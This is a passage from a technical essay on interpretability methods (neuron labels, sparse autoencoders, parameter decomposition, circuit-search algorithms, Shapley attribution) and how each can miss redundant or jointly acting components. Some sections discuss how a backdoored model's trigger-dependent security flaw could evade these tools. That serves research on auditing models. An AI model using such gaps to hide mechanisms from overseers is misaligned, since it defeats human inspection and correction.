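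This figure isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, because Cammarata counts neurons, while Shone and Dunlap count occasions on which a neuron acts. A neuron that serves one purpose in some texts and an unrelated purpose in others could count against Cammarata's figure but not Shone and Dunlap's.

Neither figure rules out a joint mechanism, because a label describes what one neuron does, not how its effects combine with those of other neurons. The six hundred components that shared the score for "Rome" could all be neurons accurately labeled "Rome", and ablating them one at a time could still fail to detect any of them.

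The labels would still help, because they give the investigator a reason to ablate those six hundred neurons together. They help less when no label mentions the behavior. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw only when neurons for "source code", "government" and a particular year are all active. Each label is accurate and describes something harmless, so reading the labels one at a time would not reveal the flaw.

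The sparsity tests don't settle this either, because they measure average loss on ordinary text. A behavior that appears in one text in a million hardly affects that average, so the discarded neurons could be essential to that behavior.

Performance on detection tasks roughly indicates how much a few readable neurons capture. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen for their meaning detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Some of the useful information may lie outside the chosen neurons, although the classifiers also benefited from the labels.

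Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, so sparsity is not a reason to prefer the features. They used the neurons to trace circuits.

### What an autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e.

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is (nearly all f are zero), b is a constant vector, and e is the reconstruction error. No part of e has a feature or a label, so an investigator who inspects and ablates only the features will neither see e nor remove it.

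Autoencoders seem to miss some parts of activation space systematically, which makes their error matter more than random noise would. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fitted a linear formula to predict e from x, using autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a similar formula explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's size.

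Engels and colleagues found that wider autoencoders, which have more features, reduced the part of the error that the linear formula could predict. In the middle layers, widening the autoencoder while keeping the number of active features fixed left the unpredictable part about the same size. Wider autoencoders also tended to do poorly on the same tokens as narrower ones.

Modest differences between two new autoencoders suggest that the unpredictable error does not consist of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would eventually include. The autoencoder trained on the unpredictable error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

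The model also uses both kinds of error. When the researchers added either kind back to the autoencoder's output, the model recovered performance roughly in proportion to how much error they restored. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part.

More recent work shows that the usual measure of reconstruction can hide most of the problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few huge activations put 70 to 99.9% of all the variance along one direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well will get a good overall score almost regardless of what else it captures. If the direction holds a share s of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

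unexplained share of everything else ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − s).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The dominant direction also distorts ablation rankings. An autoencoder can represent it with several features that each point partly along it and partly sideways, as long as the sideways parts cancel. Suppose the activation vector is (6, 0), and the autoencoder represents it with two features whose directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each feature has an activation of 5, so they contribute (3, 4) and (3, −4), which sum to (6, 0). Ablating the first leaves (3, −4), which includes a sideways signal of −4 that the original vector did not have.

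Delisle and Tan found that, in the four models they tested, removing only this sideways part of each top-ranked feature's contribution caused 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution. Another training run usually divides up the dominant direction differently. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second autoencoder trained on the same model. An investigator who ablates features one at a time could therefore mistake a cancellation inside the dictionary for a mechanism in the model.

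The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Removing the direction also reduced the error outside it by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

### Relations that a list of features omits

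An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features, with no reward for recording how those features relate to one another or what later layers do with them.

Suppose a model represents the four seasons as the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) on a circle, so that moving to the next season is a quarter turn. An autoencoder whose activations can't be negative might learn four features, one for each season. It would reconstruct every point perfectly, but the feature labels wouldn't show that the seasons form a cycle or that the model can move between them by rotation. Engels and colleagues cite evidence of circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

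A larger dictionary can make a behavior look more distributed by replacing one broad feature with several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting. An investigator who could stop a behavior by ablating one feature in a small dictionary might have to ablate a dozen together in a large one, even though the model is the same.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea with the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The model might store this fact using neurons scattered over several layers. But if we write all the network's weights as one long vector, and split that vector into a sum of others, a single vector in the sum could store the fact. Removing it should affect the model's output only when the model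 uses the fact.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for a set of these vectors, or parameter components, that together add up to the original weights. It repeats three steps on many inputs:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each parameter component matters to the output.
2. Run the network with only the k highest-ranked parameter components.
3. Adjust them so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original.

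Another penalty favors parameter components that involve few layers and simple matrices. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks, including one whose computations spanned several layers.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) identified three obstacles to using attribution-based parameter decomposition on real models. Each parameter component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to choose the number of active components (k) in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

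Gradients can miss heads that back each other up. In the earlier formula for two interchangeable heads, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x equals 2 when both heads work. A small change in x then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and both heads look unimportant.

### Removing unimportant parts in random combinations

Stochastic parameter decomposition replaces the gradient estimate with ablation. It first splits each weight matrix into many subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, so it takes much less memory than a whole parameter component.

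For each input, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is also 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, so the method may remove the subcomponent completely, partly or not at all. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances so that the network's output stays the same under these random changes. It also penalizes high importances, so that as many subcomponents as possible count as removable.

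Scaling the unimportant subcomponents by random multipliers exposes pairs that cancel each other, which switching them all off at once would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Switching off both leaves the output unchanged, so that simpler test would allow both to count as unimportant, even though switching off either one alone shifts the logit by 1. Two random multipliers are almost never equal, so the scaled contributions don't cancel and the logit changes.

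A decomposition can also pass the simpler test without explaining how the network works. For example, it could have a separate piece for every training example that reproduces the right output, with all the other pieces marked as unimportant for that example. Every output would be correct with the others switched off, but the pieces would only form a lookup table. Random multipliers leave many of the other pieces partly on, which ruins the output.

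Any set of subcomponents that includes the important ones must therefore be enough to produce the output. A decomposition that met this requirement would detect some joint mechanisms that tests of single components miss. In the two-of-three case, a decomposition that marked all three components as unimportant would fail when training removed two of them.

But a decomposition can meet the requirement without revealing backups. If either A or B is enough to produce the behavior, marking only A as important meets the requirement, because every permitted combination then includes A. The penalty on importance favors marking only A over marking both. Similarly, marking two of the three components, or 60 of the 100, would be enough. Someone who wants to disable the behavior still has to look for whatever can replace the marked parts.

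### Removing them in the worst combination found

Random combinations of subcomponents are rarely the most damaging combinations. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents count as unimportant, half of them adding 0.01 to a logit and the other half subtracting 0.01. With random multipliers, most of these effects cancel, and the logit typically shifts by about 0.3. Removing only the 5,000 that subtract would shift it by 50.

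*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore added an adversarial search. The search starts from a set of multipliers and uses gradients to change them step by step in whatever way most disrupts the output. Training then adjusts the decomposition so that these multipliers disrupt the output less. The method still uses the random combinations too. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important too often, which encourages the decomposition to separate unrelated computations.

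In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use by the end of training. On average, 205 subcomponents counted as important at each token.

The original model's loss was 2.71 nats. With random multipliers it was 2.84, and with only the important subcomponents it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. During training, the original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training compute and 2.94 after about 12%, so the important subcomponents reproduce an approximate version of the model and miss much of what it learned later.

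Attention gives the clearest example of how these units can capture behavior shared by several components. In the second layer, no query or key subcomponent was confined to a single head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing others made little difference. The behavior is spread across several heads but depends mainly on this one pair of subcomponents.

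The decomposition also avoided feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which approximate MLP layers using sparse features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. The decomposition also needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

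### What the decomposition can still miss

The adversarial search still finds damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. So removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents together can completely change the output.

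This doesn't necessarily mean those sets contain a hidden mechanism. The example with 10,000 tiny effects has the same form as the pair that adds and subtracts 1, but the tiny effects might only be interference that never matters in normal use. The researchers don't know how robust a decomposition needs to be, but they suggest judging robustness by the combinations someone would realistically remove when studying or editing the model. That standard is reasonable for editing, but less reassuring for an overseer who doesn't know in advance which combinations matter.

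Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, so a mechanism can also involve many subcomponents. The method groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token. This can separate parts of one mechanism that act at different tokens, such as the query and key parts of an induction head. The researchers rarely used the grouping step, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually. This makes labeling easier, but as with neurons, an interpretable subcomponent can still be part of a joint mechanism.

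The method may also miss rare behavior, because it learns what is important from a sample of text. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that text, the weights that implement the backdoor may have no effect on any output the method checks. The method could then mark those weights as unimportant everywhere and still pass every random and adversarial test. Decomposing the model on text that contains the trigger could reveal them, but that requires already having such text.

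## Searching for the set of components

GPT-2 Small, like BERT, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. With 100 prompts per ablation, testing every pair takes about a million runs, a modest job for such a small model, and testing every triple takes 49 million. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs, slightly more than the number of triples in GPT-2 Small. Testing all pairs is realistic for heads in models of this size, or for a shortlist of components of any kind, since 200 candidates form only 19,900 pairs. The 46,080 components that Oskin counted in a network with GPT-2 Small's architecture form more than a billion pairs, too many to test realistically.

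Testing every pair would still miss the 60-of-100 set. Faster searches skip most combinations, and which sets they miss depends on the method for choosing combinations to test.

### Greedy pruning

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a greedy search over the connections between components. The investigator supplies prompts that produce the behavior, altered prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. ACDC starts at the output and works backward, treating each connection as follows:

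1. Replace the signal on the connection with the signal from the altered prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure how far the predictions now are from the intact model's, using KL divergence.
3. If the divergence rose by less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the connection back.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year. Earlier manual work had identified all 68.

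When two components back each other up, ACDC finds only one of them. It removes the first one it tests, because the other still works, and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads was enough, and ACDC kept only one. They wrote that many easy fixes exist, but they gave priority to explaining real models.

Greedy pruning finds two of the components in the two-of-three set, where single removals and single restorations both fail, because its removals accumulate. Once it removes the first component, the other two become necessary, so it keeps them. From the 60-of-100 set, it removes the first 40 components and keeps the last 60. In general, it returns k of the n components, just enough to produce the behavior.

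Greedy pruning does worse with the hundred contributions of 0.01. If the threshold is a loss of 0.05, it removes all hundred, because each removal loses only 0.01. Using KL divergence makes this less severe because, for small changes in the logits, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Later removals therefore increase it more, and some of the hundred may survive. Which ones survive depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order also affected their results on one real task.

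### Gradients and learned masks

ACDC needs a separate run for every connection. A gradient search estimates all the effects at once, using

estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) · gradient of the score.

The estimate is exact when the score is a weighted sum of activations, so this method suits the hundred small contributions. It ranks them equally, so a long enough list includes them all. It also finds two components that must work together, because weakening either one lowers the score. But it misses backup pairs, like the one in the two-head transformer, and the two-of-three set, because the gradient is zero for every member.

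Gradient searches usually rank connections independently, so the highest-ranked ones may not form a working path. In the copying experiments of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gradient-based circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the accuracy of Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. This weakness may not be general, since a version of the same gradient method has the best average score on a standard benchmark for circuit discovery.

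Another approach is to learn a mask, which gives each component or connection a number between 0 (use the altered signal) and 1 (use the original). Training adjusts these numbers to make the masked network match the intact model, with a penalty for keeping too much. Because training evaluates the whole set together, it can keep small contributions if each improves the match by more than the penalty for keeping it. But the penalty removes spares, leaving one member of a backup pair or k members of a k-of-n set. The mask's starting values determine which ones remain.

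A mask search can also find a circuit that the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights, then searched the scrambled network for circuits that reproduced the original network's predictions. The mask search and a gradient search that used zero ablation partly succeeded, although scrambling had removed the original mechanism.

### Combining removal and restoration

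Chen and colleagues ran all three kinds of search in both directions. A restoration search selects the connections whose restoration changes the output, which reverses the results for pairs. It finds both members of a backup pair, but when two connections must work together, it finds only one of them, or neither if it uses gradients.

Comparing the two resulting circuits gives each connection a label:

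- AND (jointly required) if only the removal search finds it
- OR (interchangeable) if only the restoration search finds it
- ADDER (additive) if both find it.

Chen and colleagues also built a combined circuit. Their version of ACDC removes a connection only if its effects in the two directions add up to less than τ. For the gradient-based method, they added the estimates from the two directions. For the mask-based method, they trained a separate mask in each direction and averaged the two, because training for both goals at once can make the gradients interfere.

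The experiments compared removal-only and combined circuits in GPT-2 Small on three tasks: the Mary and John sentences, the later-year prompts, and sentences such as "Many girls insulted", where the next word should be "themselves". In each comparison, the two circuits had the same number of connections, from 100 to 5,000.

Ablating the combined circuit damaged performance more than ablating the removal-only circuit, so the combined circuit was more complete. The difference was largest for the gradient search, which finds no interchangeable connections in the removal direction. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful when found with ACDC or masks, so Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. That description understates its value to an overseer trying to disable a behavior, who needs completeness more than faithfulness.

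The combined search also gave more consistent results. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between each pair. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, combining the directions reduced the average number of differences by about 22 with ACDC, 90 with masks and 5 with gradients. They report only these reductions, not how many differences remained.

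The labels are less reliable than the circuits. If the removal circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit, many additive connections appear only in the removal circuit and are wrongly labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore made the two circuits about equal in size, which kept their measures of mislabeling low. But circuits of equal size always produce as many AND labels as OR labels, whatever the model, because each circuit contains the same number of connections that the other lacks. With ACDC, the researchers found nearly equal numbers of AND and OR connections, at least partly because of the sizes they chose.

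### What happens with two of three

A gradient search fails to find the two-of-three set whether it starts with all three components working or with none, because the score is flat at both points.

ACDC finds two of the three components. If it tests them in the order A, B, C, the removal search discards A and keeps B and C. The restoration search starts with all three disabled. Restoring A has no effect, so the search leaves A restored but excludes it from the circuit. Restoring B then brings the behavior back, so the search selects B and disables it again. Restoring C also brings the behavior back, so the search selects C too. Both searches return B and C, so the method labels them additive and omits A.

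If the restoration search uses the order C, B, A instead, it returns B and A. The method then labels C as jointly required, A as interchangeable and B as additive, although the three components are identical.

The selected sets are still useful. In a k-of-n set, the first k − 1 restorations have no effect, and each later one brings the behavior back. Greedy restoration therefore selects n − k + 1 components, the fewest whose removal ends the behavior. For the 60-of-100 set, greedy removal returns 60 components that can sustain the behavior, and greedy restoration returns 41 whose removal ends it.

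The table shows what each search returns when there is no noise and the components work side by side.

| Search | Many small contributions | Either of two | Both of two | k of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing every single component and pair | Small effects, easily lost in noise | Both | Both | All if k is n or n − 1, otherwise none |
| Greedy removal | Some or none | One | Both | k |
| Greedy restoration | Some or none | Both | One | n − k + 1 |
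| Gradients in the intact run | All, if the list is long enough | Neither | Both | All if k = n, otherwise none |
| Gradients in the altered run | All, if the list is long enough | Both | Neither | All if k = 1, otherwise none |
| Mask trained for removal | All, if the penalty is low enough | One | Both | k |

### Searching more than once

Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers they had found and then searched again. This method also recovers the member of a backup pair that ACDC leaves out. With the two-of-three set, though, ablating both components found ends the behavior, so a second search finds nothing. Ablating only one of them and searching again reveals the missing component.

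This suggests disabling as many known components as possible without losing the behavior, then testing the others one at a time. Suppose greedy removal has found 60 members of the 60-of-100 set. After the investigator disables 40 of these, exactly 60 members still work and all of them are necessary, so testing the other components one at a time finds the 40 that the first search missed. However, a behavior this close to failing may also respond to general damage, which could make unrelated components look important.

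Another option is to repeat the greedy search in random orders and pool the results. Each member of a k-of-n set then appears in a fraction k/n of the runs, or half of them for a backup pair. After ten runs, the chance of missing a particular member is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) for a backup pair and about one in ten thousand (0.4¹⁰) for the 60-of-100 set. The pooled results also include every run's false positives, so they are only candidates.

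*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping only connections that appear in most runs. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits contained different connections but were largely interchangeable. In the four larger models, the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This majority rule is sensible for describing a stable mechanism but poor for finding backups, because each member of a backup pair appears in only about half of the runs and the rule may discard both. Repeated extraction also takes a lot of compute. The whole process took about 736 GPU-hours for models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

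Bisection needs far fewer tests because it ablates large groups of components. The investigator lists the components and uses repeated halving to find the shortest stretch from the start of the list whose joint ablation ends the behavior. The last component in that stretch belongs to the set. The investigator keeps it ablated and repeats the search to find the next member, stopping when ablating only the members found so far ends the behavior.

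Suppose heads 30 and 90 in a list of 144 back each other up. The first round finds head 90, because the behavior still works with the first 89 heads ablated but fails with the first 90 ablated. The second round keeps head 90 ablated and finds head 30. The two rounds take fewer than 20 tests, while testing every pair would take 10,296. Like greedy restoration, bisection returns n − k + 1 members of a k-of-n set.

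Ablating half of a model's heads disrupts almost any behavior. Bisection therefore requires a pool of candidates that the investigator can ablate many at once without breaking the rest of the model. It also assumes that further ablations never bring the behavior back, an assumption that can fail if the pool includes components that suppress the behavior.

### Grouping components that are active together

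Investigators can also group components first, then ablate each group as a whole. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They took the five most active features at each token in each layer and discarded those that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. Each connected cluster became a candidate module.

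The researchers tested the modules on questions about the capital, currency and language of ten countries. For example, ablating the module for China and amplifying the one for Nigeria made the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. Swapping the country this way worked 96% of the time, swapping the requested fact worked 93%, and swapping both worked 90%. When the researchers used only the most influential feature for each country or fact, the rates were 83%, 83% and 75%.

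These results suggest that the information is spread over several features, although one feature carries much of it. A fairer comparison would have compared each module with an equal number of individually influential features. The method worked less well on verb transformations such as past tense, where the corresponding rates for modules were 48%, 23% and 19%. The grouping is automatic, but Deng and colleagues chose by hand which modules represented each concept, using different rules for different tasks.

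Grouping components by co-activation ignores how they combine to produce the output, so it could group all members of the 60-of-100 set as easily as a pair, if they are active at the same tokens. But it can also include components that are active at those tokens and contribute nothing. It misses preempted backups, because they are inactive in the intact run. It also separates components that act at different tokens, which may include the three neurons that jointly triggered a security flaw. Grouping heads by their weights, as Wang did for copying, doesn't depend on when they are active.

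### Why an exact search is hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that finding small sets exactly is hard even in simple multilayer perceptrons. They asked whether a network contains a set of at most u neurons that reproduces its output on a given input, and whether it contains a set of at most u neurons whose ablation changes that output. Both problems are NP-complete, as is deciding whether a variable is a cause under Halpern's definition.

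Both problems remain hard when the network has few layers or the set is small. Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard under all five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Finding a small circuit that works on every possible input is even harder.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence suggests otherwise, since existing searches often return unfaithful or oversized circuits and perform inconsistently across tasks. But some of that inconsistency could come from redundancy, which means a search can have many correct answers.

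An investigator who already has a shortlist of components can feasibly test whether ablating any subset of it, up to a given size, breaks the behavior. The computation required grows exponentially with the length of the shortlist but not with the size of the model. A shortlist of 20 components has 1,350 subsets of up to three members and about a million subsets altogether. The investigator can check all of them but will learn nothing about backup components that aren't on the list.

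### Minimal circuits and missing backups

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes searches that are guaranteed to find a faithful circuit with few or no unnecessary parts, and distinguishes four degrees of minimality. The last column applies the paper's formulas to GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections, ignoring constant factors.

| Type of circuit | What it guarantees | Order of the number of tests | For 32,000 connections |
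|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | log n | 15 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | n² | 1 billion |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | n, under the condition below | 32,000 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | No efficient method known | – |

In their example, six components take two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Combining all six outputs with ⊕ always gives x₂, because the repeated terms cancel in pairs and the 0 has no effect.

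The full set is quasi-minimal because removing the component that computes x₂ breaks it, while removing the one that always outputs 0 does not. The first three components are locally minimal because removing any one breaks the circuit. Removing both copies of x₁, however, leaves x₂, which is correct. The set {x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂} is subset-minimal because it gives x₂ and neither member does so on its own. The component x₂ alone is cardinally minimal.

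Finding a quasi-minimal circuit by bisection takes little computation. The search adds components in a fixed order and looks for a point where adding one more makes the circuit faithful. That component is essential to the resulting circuit, but many of the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding such circuits, and that its speed makes it unlikely to solve the harder problems.

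A single greedy pass can guarantee a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call this condition monotonicity. When it holds, a component necessary in a larger circuit stays necessary as the circuit shrinks, so the search never has to test it again. The example above violates monotonicity because x₂ alone is faithful, but adding one copy of x₁ makes the output wrong. In language models, heads that suppress the right answer can also violate it. Niels and Iván give further counterexamples in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, including incomplete circuits that become complete when components are removed.

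Hadad and colleagues make faithfulness monotonic by requiring the circuit to match the model across a continuous range of replacement activations. If this range includes every activation that can occur on the test inputs, and every mixture of activations from different inputs, adding a component to the circuit only narrows the set of replacements under which it must match the model. Neural network verification software can then prove that the match holds.

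Such proofs are slow. In a simpler experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits, the researchers certified only that the circuit matched the model over a range of inputs, which raised the average search time from 0.3 to 612 seconds. All of the certified circuits matched the model over the whole range, compared with only 19% of those found by testing sample inputs. This kind of verification does not yet scale to large language models.

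A search can meet any of these guarantees and still miss backup components. If A and B back each other up, {A} meets all four definitions of minimality, but {A, B} fails even the weakest because removing either component leaves a working circuit. A search for minimal circuits therefore leaves out one of them by design.

Disabling the behavior requires a different kind of set, which Hadad and colleagues call a blocking set. No faithful circuit can leave out all the components in a blocking set. Under monotonicity, the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that shares at least one member with every faithful circuit. This is {A, B} for the backup pair, but either component alone is enough when the two must work together. Chen and colleagues derive the same contrast for connections. The smallest faithful circuit includes one connection from each interchangeable group and all the jointly required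 ones, while the smallest set whose removal does the most damage includes all the interchangeable connections and one from each jointly required group.

Hadad and colleagues approximate the smallest circuit by listing blocking sets in order of size, up to three members in their experiments. This amounts to ablating single components, then pairs, then triples, and skipping any set that contains a blocking set already found. For GPT-2 Small's heads, this would take up to 497,784 tests. An overseer might find the list more useful than the circuit, because removing any set on it stops the circuit from working.

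Some blocking sets will be useless for targeted removal. An early component that the whole model depends on is a blocking set for almost every behavior, and it may well be the smallest one. The search therefore needs a second score, such as prediction loss on ordinary text, to reject sets that stop the behavior only by damaging the model.

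## Assigning credit to components and their combinations

A search returns a set of components, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes or how they depend on one another. An investigator can estimate both by switching off many different combinations of these components and scoring the model each time.

### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a network, start with all the components under study disabled and restore them one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in score when it is restored, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

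φ(i) = average of [v(components restored before i, plus i) − v(components restored before i)].

The credits in any one order add up to v(all) − v(∅), so the Shapley values do too.

If either of two components is enough for a behavior, the one restored first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each is restored first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the behavior needs both, the one restored second gets the credit, and each again has a value of 1/2. If it needs any two of three components, the second one restored gets the credit. Each is second in a third of the orders, so each has a value of 1/3. If it needs any 60 of 100 components, the sixtieth one restored gets the credit, so each has a value of 0.01.

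The Shapley value therefore credits every member of these sets, including the ones that single removal and single restoration both miss. But it doesn't show how the members combine. The components of a backup pair have the same values as those of a pair needed together, and a member of the 60-of-100 set has the same value as one of a hundred components that each add 0.01.

Brain researchers used this approach long before interpretability researchers did. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004) introduced a Shapley analysis for experiments that disable several parts of a nervous system at once. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues noted in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) that most biological studies had disabled one element at a time, often with little visible effect. Deutscher, Meilijson and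 colleagues raised the same concern about genetics in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (2008).

### Interactions between pairs

To separate a backup pair from a pair needed together, an investigator can average interactions as well as individual effects. With a set T of other components working, the adding interaction of A and B is

v(T + A + B) − v(T + A) − v(T + B) + v(T).

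The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the possible sets T. Each size of T gets the same total weight, divided equally among the sets of that size. When A and B are the only components, T is always empty, so the index is −1 for a backup pair and +1 for a pair needed together.

For the two-of-three set, the index is zero, because a pair's interaction is +1 with the third component off and −1 with it on, and the two cancel. Only the three-way term is nonzero:

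v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅) = 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) show in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that this cancellation happens for every pair whenever the output depends on a majority of the components. The same reasoning applies to other thresholds. In a k-of-n set, a pair's interaction is +1 when k − 2 of the other components work, −1 when k − 1 work, and 0 otherwise. The index gives these two sizes equal weight, so the interactions cancel unless one of the sizes is impossible, which happens only when k is 1 or n. The pairwise index is therefore zero for every k from 2 to n − 1, which are exactly the thresholds where single removal and single restoration both fail.

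Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, that avoids this cancellation. When limited to single components and pairs, it assigns each component the effect of restoring it alone and divides the rest of the score among the pairs. In the two-of-three set, each component gets 0 and each pair gets 1/3, so the interaction is visible. But the index gives the same values when all three components are necessary, so it can't show whether they can replace one another.

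| Case | Shapley value of each component | Pairwise Shapley interaction | Pairwise Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 100 contributions of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Either of two | 1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| Both of two | 1/2 | +1 | +1 |
| Two of three | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three of three | 1/3 | +1/2 | 1/3 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0002 |

Computing exact values requires scoring every subset of components, which is practical for a short list. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten GPT-2 Small heads on the indirect-object task, using five samples of prompts. This took about 21 minutes on one CPU. Pairs of heads with the same role were mostly redundant. Three heads that the paper describes as invisible to activation patching (4.11, 9.9 and 10.0) contributed substantially through pairs. However, Wang and colleagues had already identified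 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers in 2022 using path patching, a different test of single heads.

Larger models need approximations. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a pairwise approximation to estimate Shapley values for the 704 heads of TinyLlama on math problems, and found the most important heads in layers 8 to 16. An approximation that uses only the effects of single heads and pairs would give no credit to any member of a 60-of-100 set.

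### Random ablation masks

Another way to estimate credit is to ablate a random selection of components, record the score, and repeat with new selections. For each component, the investigator then compares the average score when it was kept with the average score when it was ablated, so every run provides evidence about every component.

Suppose each component is kept independently with probability p. The difference between the two averages then estimates the component's average effect, which depends on p. A component in a backup pair matters only when the other is removed, so its average effect is 1 − p. A component in a pair needed together matters only when the other is kept, so its average effect is p. A component in the two-of-three set matters when exactly one of the other two is kept, which has probability 2p(1 − p). A component in the 60-of-100 set matters when exactly 59 of the other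 99 are kept.

| Case | Half kept | 60% kept | 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 100 contributions of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Both of two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Two of three | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.013 | 0.081 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The Shapley value is the average of this effect over all values of p from 0 to 1. Effects of 1 − p and p both average to 1/2, so they give the same Shapley value, but repeating the experiment with different values of p can reveal the difference between them.

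### How many runs a threshold of 60 needs

With N runs, about pN keep a given component and (1 − p)N ablate it. If σ² is the variance of the score between runs, the variance of the difference between the two averages is about

σ²/(pN) + σ²/((1 − p)N) = σ²/(p(1 − p)N).

Suppose the investigator wants the standard error to be a quarter of the average effect Δ, so that few irrelevant components look important by chance. Then

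N = 16σ² / (p(1 − p)Δ²).

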